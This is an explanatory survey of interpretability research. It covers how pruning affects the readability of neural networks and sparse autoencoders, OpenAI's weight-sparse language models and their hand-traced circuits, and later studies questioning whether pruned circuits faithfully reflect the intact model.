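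A later result seems to contradict theirs. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pruned a smaller image network, ResNet-18, in eight rounds. Each round removed 40% of the remaining weights, which left about 1.7% at the end. After each round they reset the remaining weights to their random initial values and examined the units before retraining. The share of interpretable units rose from round to round, although the only change was that more weights were zero. Some of the newly interpretable units matched simple concepts such as colours.

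Frankle and Bau compared trained networks before and after pruning, while Khan and colleagues compared random networks with more or fewer weights removed. Training had determined which weights to remove from the random networks, so the pattern of zeros carried information about the task into them. This does not show that pruning makes a trained network's units clearer.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies how zeros alone can have this effect. Its networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, had to detect whether all four inputs were on in at least one of several groups. A fixed or learned matrix first mixed the inputs, so the raw weights looked random. Multiplying the weights by this matrix shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. A neuron that responds positively to all four inputs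 of a group has a code for that group.

In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept the quarter of the weights that were largest after training:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained, all weights | 97.8% |
| Trained, largest quarter of weights only | 72.5% |
| The same quarter at their initial values | 85.6% |
| The same quarter after retraining | 96.3% |

Removing weights from the initial network created many new codes, because a neuron's response to an input is a sum of many terms, and removing a term can change the sum's sign. For instance, if the terms are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, the response is −0.1. Removing the last term makes it +0.1, which may be the sign the code requires.

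After pruning and resetting, one neuron was on course to have codes for four groups. Retraining moved one of these codes to another neuron, but the first neuron still had three, so the neurons did not end up with one group each. The retrained network was nearly as accurate as the original dense one, but its codes were distributed differently among the neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that these are toy networks and that the account may not extend to larger ones.

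Heavy pruning can also change which evidence a network relies on. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) fitted simple models to predict a bird's species, or whether a skin lesion was malignant, from named concepts detectable in the pruned network. Before pruning, the skin network's three most important concepts for malignancy were clinically relevant. When only 23% of its weights remained, the top three included "typical pigment network", a skin pattern that is not a sign of malignancy. Heat maps for the bird network also began to highlight the background.

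By then the bird network's accuracy had dropped from 84.8% to 48%, with about 28% of its weights left, whereas Frankle and Bau's network kept its full accuracy with 17% left. Some of the top concepts for the birds had already changed when 90% of the weights remained, perhaps because many descriptions, such as "grey breast" and "grey underparts", are nearly interchangeable. These experiments test what drives a prediction, so their results do not conflict with the number of interpretable units staying steady.

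### Pruned language models

If pruning made a language model's representations simpler, they should be easier for a sparse autoencoder to reproduce. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new autoencoders on three models before and after pruning. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

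| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Variance the autoencoder missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 64.2 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20%, magnitude | 93.8 | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60%, Wanda | 110,751 | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 17.7 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, Wanda | 53.1 | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, magnitude | 2,583 | 48.7% |

Gemma 3's activations became easier to reproduce, which Borobia and colleagues interpret as a sign of simpler geometry. But the clearest improvement occurred in a model that predicted text about as well as a random guess among 110,751 tokens. Llama's activations became slightly harder to reproduce after Wanda pruning and much harder after magnitude pruning.

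Borobia and colleagues also matched features between the autoencoders for the original and pruned models. Rarely active features survived best. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, 91% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 23% of the most frequent fifth. Some caution is needed, because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same point, rare features might match only because they had received little training. But Duan, who avoided this problem by using a single fixed autoencoder, also found frequently active features more vulnerable.

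Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned models as new autoencoders trained on them.

The pruning method matters because a small weight on a large input can have more effect than a large weight on a small one. Removing a weight of 0.1 from an input of size 10 changes the output by 1, while removing a weight of 0.3 from an input of size 1 changes it by only 0.3. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, and Wanda the second. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, express the total effect on a layer as

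ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is the layer's input, ΔW is the change in its weights and E is the average over inputs. They prove a bound which implies that an existing autoencoder's root-mean-square error grows by at most (1 + L)ε, where L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Their experiments on four models agree that Wanda preserves the autoencoders' usefulness better than magnitude pruning, and that the middle layers are the most sensitive.

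An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error even when the pruned model no longer works. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, an autoencoder made for the original model failed to explain only 2.4% of the variance, up from 1.1% before pruning, but the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020. Gupte and colleagues (2026) therefore also test whether individual features stay separate and whether ablating them still has the intended effect.

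### Why compression need not simplify

Engineers choose compression methods that preserve a model's behaviour. GPTQ and Wanda preserve it by limiting the change in each layer's output, so the better they work, the more of the original computation they keep, including any neurons that serve several functions. Neither the original training nor the compression optimized for readability.

Pruning also seldom removes the connections that make a neuron polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to city names through a weight of 0.6, to dates through a weight of 0.5, and to forty other things through weights of 0.02. Magnitude pruning can remove the forty small weights, which makes the neuron's description shorter and more accurate, but the neuron still responds to both city names and dates.

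In real networks, weights usually connect a neuron to residual channels rather than directly to features. A feature that spans hundreds of channels can still affect the neuron after half of those connections are removed. In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks, for example, three quarters of the weights were zero, but the neurons still responded to many of the original inputs.

Pruning a trained network also usually stops long before a neuron has few enough inputs to list. ResNet-50 tolerated pruning to 17% of its weights, but at that density a neuron with 4,096 possible inputs would still have about 690, compared with about four in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

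## What did training language models with almost all weights at zero show?

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with almost all of their weights at zero, rather than having weights set to zero after training. Some of the circuits in these models were small enough to draw in full, and the researchers used one drawing to predict mistakes that they then confirmed. But they explained only a few simple behaviours this way, and the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

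Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, explains the choice of constraint in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He wants few connections between features. In a dense model, two unrelated features can appear connected because their directions overlap. If the features are individual neurons and residual channels, and most of the weights between them are exactly zero, most such connections cannot exist. Gao considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

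### Training with few connections

The models had nearly the same design as GPT-2. Most had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and read up to 256 tokens at a time. They learned from Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models. About 10 billion tokens of this code were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The researchers hoped the simple portion would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models.

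After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, so the pattern of connections can keep changing. Suppose it keeps two weights out of three, and the current values are 0.5, 0.04 and 0. If an update changes them to 0.5, 0.03 and 0.05, the procedure sets the second weight to zero and keeps the third. BitNet's latent weights accumulate small updates, but here a weight that isn't kept goes back to zero at every step. To form a new connection, a weight must therefore go from zero to more than the smallest kept weight in a single update. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients for all the weights, including those at zero, and these can make the update larger.

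Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stays nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights also applies to the token embeddings and the biases (the constants that units add to their sums). A table that scores each possible next token using only the current token stays dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. The table also means the sparse layers don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

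The researchers also restricted activations, allowing only the quarter of values with the largest magnitude to be nonzero inside each layer and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between ability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Reducing the share of nonzero weights also made the values in the residual stream more concentrated, with most near zero and a few large.

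### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. Five of them give an idea of the difficulty:

| Task | Choice |
|---|---|
| Close a string with the mark that opened it | `')` or `")` |
| Close a flat or a nested list | `]` or `]]` |
| Continue after a variable that holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
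| Open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name | `'r'` or `'w'` |
| Continue a for-loop or a while-loop | `in` or `:` |

For each task, a pruning procedure removes nodes from the model, searching for the smallest part that can still do the task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest feed-forward circuit has three nodes (one read point, one neuron and one write point) and two edges.

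The procedure gives each node an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and keeps the node if the number is positive. It adjusts these numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes kept. Keeping or removing a node is an all-or-nothing choice, so the procedure uses an approximate gradient, much as the straight-through estimator does for binary weights. A removed node is fixed at its average activation over the training text. Finding good settings took 256 pruning runs for each model and task.

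The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Guessing between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. Pruned models are often over- or underconfident, so the researchers first rescale and shift the output scores. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in principle.

Another common test replaces a node's activation with its value from the other prompt in a pair, but this can miss part of a circuit. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations leaves the name intact and the nodes that carry it seem unnecessary. Replacing an activation with its average over the whole training text does remove the name. In early experiments, circuits chosen by swapping scored well more easily but looked unsatisfactory on inspection.

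### Smaller circuits and weaker models

The main comparison was between a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given accuracy.

Part of this difference may come from counting edges instead of nodes. In a dense model, 40 nodes on each side of a weight matrix have 1,600 edges between them. If only one connection in 16 is nonzero, the same nodes have 100 edges. The ratio therefore does not show that the sparse model uses fewer neurons or channels for each task, although a circuit with fewer edges is still easier for a person to trace.

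The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. When the researchers ablated only the circuit's nodes, the model performed much worse on the task.

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

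Width helps because it spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. Suppose 4,000 neurons can take input from 1,000 residual channels, and 40,000 of the 4 million possible weights are nonzero. Each neuron then has ten incoming connections on average. If we double the number of neurons and channels but keep 40,000 nonzero weights, the average falls to five. The wider model can still do anything the narrower one could, because the extra units can go unused.

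In the wider model, each neuron has a shorter description, which is what matters to someone studying one neuron at a time. The description of the whole model is longer by two bits per weight, because each of the 40,000 weights now has four times as many possible positions.

The models in this comparison had 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the largest had 1.9 billion weights in total. Plots by Gao and colleagues show that the models' average circuits had very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made these circuits larger.

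Few people could make sense of a diagram with thousands of edges, so the researchers picked three tasks across two models whose circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each task. They removed leftover nodes by hand and tested their descriptions of the rest by changing activations.

### Closing a string

The clearest of the three circuits has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It ends a string with `")` if the string starts with `("`, and with `')` if it starts with `('`.

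As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, the model first encodes double quotation marks in one residual channel and single ones in another. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects the double mark and another detects the single mark. Both neurons write to the same two residual channels. They push one channel in the same direction, so it indicates that there is a quotation mark of either type. They push the other in opposite directions, so its sign indicates the type. With simplified values, the result is:

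| Token | Double-mark neuron | Single-mark neuron | "Any mark" channel | "Type" channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text calls the last two neurons, but its diagram shows them as residual channels that combine the outputs of both neurons.

An attention head in layer 10 completes the computation. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It scores the current position's query against the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this head, the key comes from the "any mark" channel and the value comes from the "type" channel. The query is nearly constant, so the head gives high weight to quotation marks regardless of the current position.

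Suppose the opening quotation mark scores 6 and the other 19 tokens score 0. Its attention weight is then e⁶/(e⁶ + 19) ≈ 0.96, and the head outputs about +0.96 for a double mark or −0.96 for a single one. The head writes this value to a fifth residual channel, and the model predicts the matching closing mark.

This account uses all nine edges. Two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, and three connect the attention head to its inputs and output. The researchers also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value raised the loss on ordinary training text by 0.000026 per token, while zeroing that part of the head raised it by 0.000147.

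The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including connections that this circuit doesn't use. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, four such parts would have 16,384 edges. Because the sparse model's parts have so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit just by following connections, without choosing a task first. That would remove a major limitation of the method, because pruning can only find circuits for behaviours that researchers have already thought to test.

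The circuit's output channel also had a clear meaning on ordinary training text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel because its meaning was unusually clear. The nine edges cannot fully explain the channel's behaviour, since a head that only detects an opening quotation mark would still detect it after the string had ended. Other connections presumably cancel the signal after that point.

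### Counting brackets

The next circuit, from a different model, determines whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. In Python, a list of lists such as `[[5, 3], [2, 8]]` ends with `]]`.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up to produce a value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero, so it gives all positions so far equal weight and writes their average value to a residual channel, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.

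A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no decision. It has an attention sink, a fixed alternative that takes up the head's attention unless a token scores higher. The depth channel supplies the query, so a token outscores the sink only when the average is high. The head then writes to a channel that makes the model output `]]`.

This circuit actually measures how common opening brackets are in the text, which is only a rough guide to nesting depth. It should therefore fail when the two come apart. The following example uses a made-up threshold of 0.12:

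| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | `]]` (wrong) |

The researchers produced both kinds of mistake. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. They also tested nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth channel's activation shrank and the probability of the correct `]]` fell, until `]` became more likely. This happened in both the complete model and the pruned circuit.

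These predictions are the paper's best evidence of understanding, because the researchers derived their explanation from the original task and it correctly predicted the model's behaviour on a different kind of input. A circuit that only reproduced the right answers would not have predicted that behaviour.

A later version of the paper reports that similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists, so sparse weights are not the cause of the weakness. This failure doesn't show that the dense models average brackets in the same way, because they could fail for other reasons.

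The circuit is also more complicated than this description suggests. To draw it with only 7 nodes and 4 edges, the researchers had to remove some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescale two activations to compensate. For example, layer 3 seems mainly to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. When they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The linear function therefore left about a sixth of the contribution's effect unexplained. The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition if the removed parts are not redundant.

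### Following a variable

The last circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name. Gao and colleagues believe it has two steps. First, when the code defines the variable, for instance with `current = set()`, an attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. Then, when the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the position with the copied name, which is `set()`, and copies the type from there.

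This is the same pattern as the induction head in Friedman and colleagues' letter-and-number program. They could read their program line by line, whereas this account covers only part of what the sparse model does. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial but says they can still predict the model's behaviour.

| | Closing a string | Counting brackets | Following a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
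| Parts described | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 6 channels | 7 attention channels |
| Edges to the rest of the model | 41 | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | 100 |
| Confidence in the explanation | "confident" | "reasonably confident" | "believe" |
| Traceable without choosing a task first | probably | probably not | perhaps not |

The string circuit is therefore unusual even among circuits that the researchers selected for simplicity. OpenAI has publicly released the model that contains the other two circuits, as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so other people can examine them. The model has 0.4 billion weights, including the zeros.

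### What remained tangled

Sparse weights reduced polysemanticity without eliminating it. In the circuits for harder tasks, a concept often spreads over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be an efficient way to compute, in which case training will keep producing it. This would fit the finite-geometry example, where features with only four connections each still shared channels. The second is that the models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

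Many nodes also carry information in the size of their activation. The bracket-depth channel has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which lets the model attend more to recent tokens. Explaining such a node means describing how strongly it activates as well as when.

To test how much these sizes matter, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits could still do their tasks, although the results were noisy. Circuits from wider models tended to do better, and so did circuits from models with more nonzero weights. But allowing more nonzero weights also makes circuits larger. The sparsest weights did not produce the most discrete activations, perhaps because a model with fewer connections has to send more information through each one.

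The researchers also acknowledge that averaging is a weak test of faithfulness. They compare it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method with two requirements. First, swapping two activations that an explanation treats as equivalent should not affect performance. Second, giving a node that the explanation treats as irrelevant any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance either. The circuits met the first requirement only for some tasks, and early results suggested that the second was much harder to meet than the averaging test. The researchers argue that averaging is still informative because the artificial activations it introduces should usually harm a circuit's performance, making the circuit look worse than it is.

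A later study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but argues that the circuits may not match the model's true computation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report that individual weights in such models appear interpretable.

Most of each model also remains unexplained. The three circuits studied by hand account for a tiny part of what a model needs to predict Python code. Randomly chosen nodes seemed "somewhat interpretable", but this was an informal impression. The researchers also note that these models probably don't represent very complex concepts.

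### Why zeros are expensive

A zero weight saves computation only if the hardware can skip it. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do not fit this pattern. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Even under ideal conditions, skipping zeros in the slower units would be faster only if more than 94% of the weights were zero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found it faster only when more than 99% were zero.

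Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. The procedure has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which weights to keep. The optimizer also stores running averages for all of them, and training begins with a dense model. So a model with 1.9 billion weights needs about the same resources to train as a dense model of that size, even if only 1.9 million of its weights end up nonzero. Many neurons also become permanently inactive during training, which wastes more computation.

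Better software could make sparse training more efficient, and the researchers consider most of these engineering problems solvable. But they do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. Such a chip would have to send each weight separately to the right place, and the extra wiring would take up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. They conclude that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

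Gao and colleagues aim for a fully understood model of moderate ability, roughly that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a forum summary, they suggest that understanding such a model could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. They also hope that the same kinds of circuit recur in dense models, so researchers would know what to look for there.

The evidence for this hope is limited so far. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models that started from different random values. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so models with different circuits could still make similar errors. The shared failure on long lists is more specific evidence, but it is only one case.

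Circuits for more complex behaviour could also be too large to read. In a comment on the forum summary, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour will probably be extremely large, perhaps too large for researchers to interpret without automated tools. The paper also raises the possibility that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

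### Attempts to go further

Gao and colleagues found it difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The ternary model BitNet b1.58 2B4T has about 1.2 billion nonzero weights, roughly 80 times the 14.8 million in the least sparse models of Gao and colleagues' main comparison.

A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this limit as an open challenge, along with the extra computation. They consider it promising that wider sparse models have smaller circuits at the same performance, but nobody appears to have published a weight-sparse language model that is larger than the original ones and equally readable.

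The paper proposes two ways to reduce the computation that sparse models need. One is to combine weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, so that the model uses only some of its weights on each token. This might also let a model have more nonzero weights without more superposition. The other is to train a sparse model on a narrow but important type of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, without trying to explain everything else the model does.

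OpenAI also suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the paper includes a first attempt to link a sparse model to a dense one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) likewise rewrites the weights of dense models, to avoid the computation needed to train sparse ones.

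## Do the explanations of weight-sparse models hold up?

Two later studies checked explanations of weight-sparse models and reached different conclusions because they checked different things. Jacob Drori found that pruned circuits can misrepresent the original model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead examined individual weights in the unpruned model. They found that far more weights had a short, accurate description in sparse models than in dense ones, but most weights in both had none.

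### Repeating the experiment on short stories

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori followed the training method of Gao and colleagues closely but used simple English stories instead of Python code. The post compares four models, each with two layers and 2 billion tokens of training text:

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
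|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Drori then pruned the models on three tasks:

- After "when leo ran to the beach", the model should continue with "he".
- After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it should continue with "her", which refers to the first name.
- After a short sentence, it should choose between a question mark and a full stop.

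The main result mostly held. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same accuracy. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, but the sixteen-fold difference in the original work was in edges, so the post does not test that figure. The models also had different numbers of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rough.

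The circuits also looked readable. In the task with two names, an attention head in the second layer writes a value that is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male. A positive value makes "him" less likely. The head reads this information from two channels that respond to male and female names. It attends most to the beginning of the sentence, so the first name affects the value more than the second.

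### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then applied the pruning procedure to a task the model does not perform. The target word was "is" after a sentence opening that contained a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one that contained a female name. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of about 95%.

The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but worrying that 30 were enough. Those 30 nodes don't explain the model's behaviour, because the intact model does not do the nonsense task.

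The model already distinguishes male names from female ones, so the pruning only had to connect that distinction to two new words. The experiment is best read as evidence that pruning can create a false link between real parts of a model. Someone who saw only the finished circuit could not tell which links were false.

### Masks can do the work of training

Earlier research gave reason to expect this. A pruning procedure learns a mask, a list of which parts of the network to keep, and researchers had found that a good mask can make an untrained network perform well.

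*Slot Machines* (2021) describes one of the first such results, in which researchers gave every connection of a random network a probability of being kept, then adjusted these probabilities but not the weights. With the resulting masks, which they called "supermasks", the network did better than chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) went further with image recognition. As random networks became wider and deeper, the best subnetwork its search found approached the accuracy of a network with trained weights.

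The same is true of transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built every layer of a translation model by applying a different mask to the same layer of random weights. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation tests, measured in BLEU, which is based on overlap with human translations. With token embeddings from a trained model, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the scores of fully trained transformers.

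Masks are this powerful because there are so many of them. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, so specifying one choice takes about 290 bits. By comparison, matching each of the ten names in Drori's stories to one of two words takes only ten bits. Nearly all choices of nodes would produce useless output, but the search only has to find one that works.

A commenter on the post objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. The commenter argued that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that this doesn't prove we can't infer a screw's purpose from its shape. Drori replied that lottery tickets still need training after pruning, whereas the random networks here get none, and the commenter conceded the point. The screw comparison still illustrates the problem, which is that the nodes in a circuit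 may work together either because training shaped them to or because the search found a combination that happens to work.

### What the pruned circuits got wrong

Drori directly compared the circuits with the intact models. In one circuit for the simple pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the intact model, this head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that determine where the head attends, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token.

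The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. In an eight-token sentence, the head averages one strong value with seven near zero, so the name's signal arrives at an eighth of its strength, which is enough to choose the pronoun. Someone studying this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, even though locating it is an important part of what the model does.

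Other nodes changed their function when the rest of the model was gone:

| Task | In the pruned circuit | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names | At the end of the sentence, shows the gender of the first name | At the end of the sentence, does not depend on the first name |
| Punctuation | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

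The change in the first row is fairly mild, since the node's value appears to be higher for male names than for female ones in both cases. The other two changes are more serious. In the pruned circuit, the punctuation node makes a question mark more or less likely depending on whether the sentence is a question. It can't do this in the intact model, because its value there doesn't carry that information.

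### The right answer for the wrong reason

A circuit can also follow a different rule from the model and still pass its test. In the task with two names, Drori pruned using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. Two rules give the right answer in all of these sentences, but only one of them is right when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Correct | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
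|---|---|---|---|---|
| leo | mia | him | him | him |
| rita | alex | her | her | her |
| rita | mia | her | her | him (wrong) |
| leo | alex | him | him | her (wrong) |

The intact model, with 3,072 residual channels, was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name, but the second name may have some influence, since accuracy was lower when the genders were the same.

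Drori ran the pruning procedure 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits followed the wrong rule and gave the correct answer a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. The runs used the same model, task and settings, so the random starting point alone could determine which of two contradictory explanations a researcher would get.

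Gao and colleagues' explanation of how their model counts brackets passed this kind of test, because it correctly predicted the intact model's mistakes on new kinds of input. A circuit for the two-name task that followed the wrong rule would have failed the same test.

### How normalization lets a few nodes do the work of many

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model reads from it. When pruning removes most of what the model writes to the stream, the stream shrinks, and normalization magnifies what is left.

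Suppose that ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction that favours "she", for a total of 5. Everything else in the stream has a length of 50 in other directions, so the whole vector has a length of about 50.2. Dividing by this length leaves a signal of 5/50.2 ≈ 0.10. Now suppose that pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and reduces everything else to a length of 1:

| | Signal for "she" | Length of the whole vector | Signal after normalization |
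|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 | 50.2 | 0.10 |
| Pruned model | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| Pruned model, original scale | 0.5 | 50.2 | 0.01 |

The pruned model gives a stronger answer than the intact one, even though it has lost nine of the ten nodes that produced the answer. Drori confirmed that the final residual stream was smaller in pruned models. The last row of the table shows a fix Drori tried, which runs the intact model first, records the scale at each normalization step, and uses the same scales in the pruned model.

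With the scales fixed this way, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Their answers on same-gender sentences improved in the model with 3,072 channels but worsened in the one with 1,024. This surprised Drori, who suggests that the pruning settings, chosen once for each model and task, may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. Fixing the scales does not solve the problem, though Drori still considers it the right choice in principle.

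### What the original checks can show

Gao and colleagues had checked that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) expresses these two checks as scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

completeness = (circuit removed − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

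For example, suppose the intact model gets 90% of answers right and a model with everything ablated gets 50%. If the circuit alone gets 86% right, its faithfulness score is 36/40 = 0.9. If the model gets 54% right without the circuit, the completeness score is 4/40 = 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Both scores measure only task performance, so they don't fully test faithfulness in the broader sense of matching how the model works. In Drori's pronoun circuit, removing the value nodes might well ruin the intact model's answers. That would show that the model depends on those nodes, but not that it also depends on the attention pattern missing from the circuit. A node can also be necessary in the intact model for a different reason than it is useful in the pruned circuit.

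Ablation introduces artificial activations, which Gao and colleagues expected to harm a circuit far more often than help it. That may be true for a typical set of nodes, but pruning searches a vast number of sets for one with a low loss, so it will find sets that the artificial activations help, if they exist.

Drori's criticism has limits. The post did not re-examine the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand, and it used a different ablation method. Drori also stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning procedure and are little evidence of whether training with sparse weights is promising. Drori recommends finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning procedure to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

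### What should replace the removed parts?

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers can use resampling, which sets the parts outside a circuit to their values on a different prompt. Each method changes the inputs the circuit receives.

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, although a commenter's own experiments had generally shown the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, but they would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Zero ablation also worsens the normalization problem, because a removed node adds nothing to the size of the residual stream.

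Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice matters in ordinary dense models. They started with circuits that other researchers had published, and replaced some parts with others to produce many circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked which circuit gave the intact model's answers more often on new prompts. (For a task about comparing years, they checked which circuit gave more correct answers.) They then checked whether the usual faithfulness score, which compares output probabilities, favoured the other one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the score favoured the worse circuit:

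| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Give a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Complete Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
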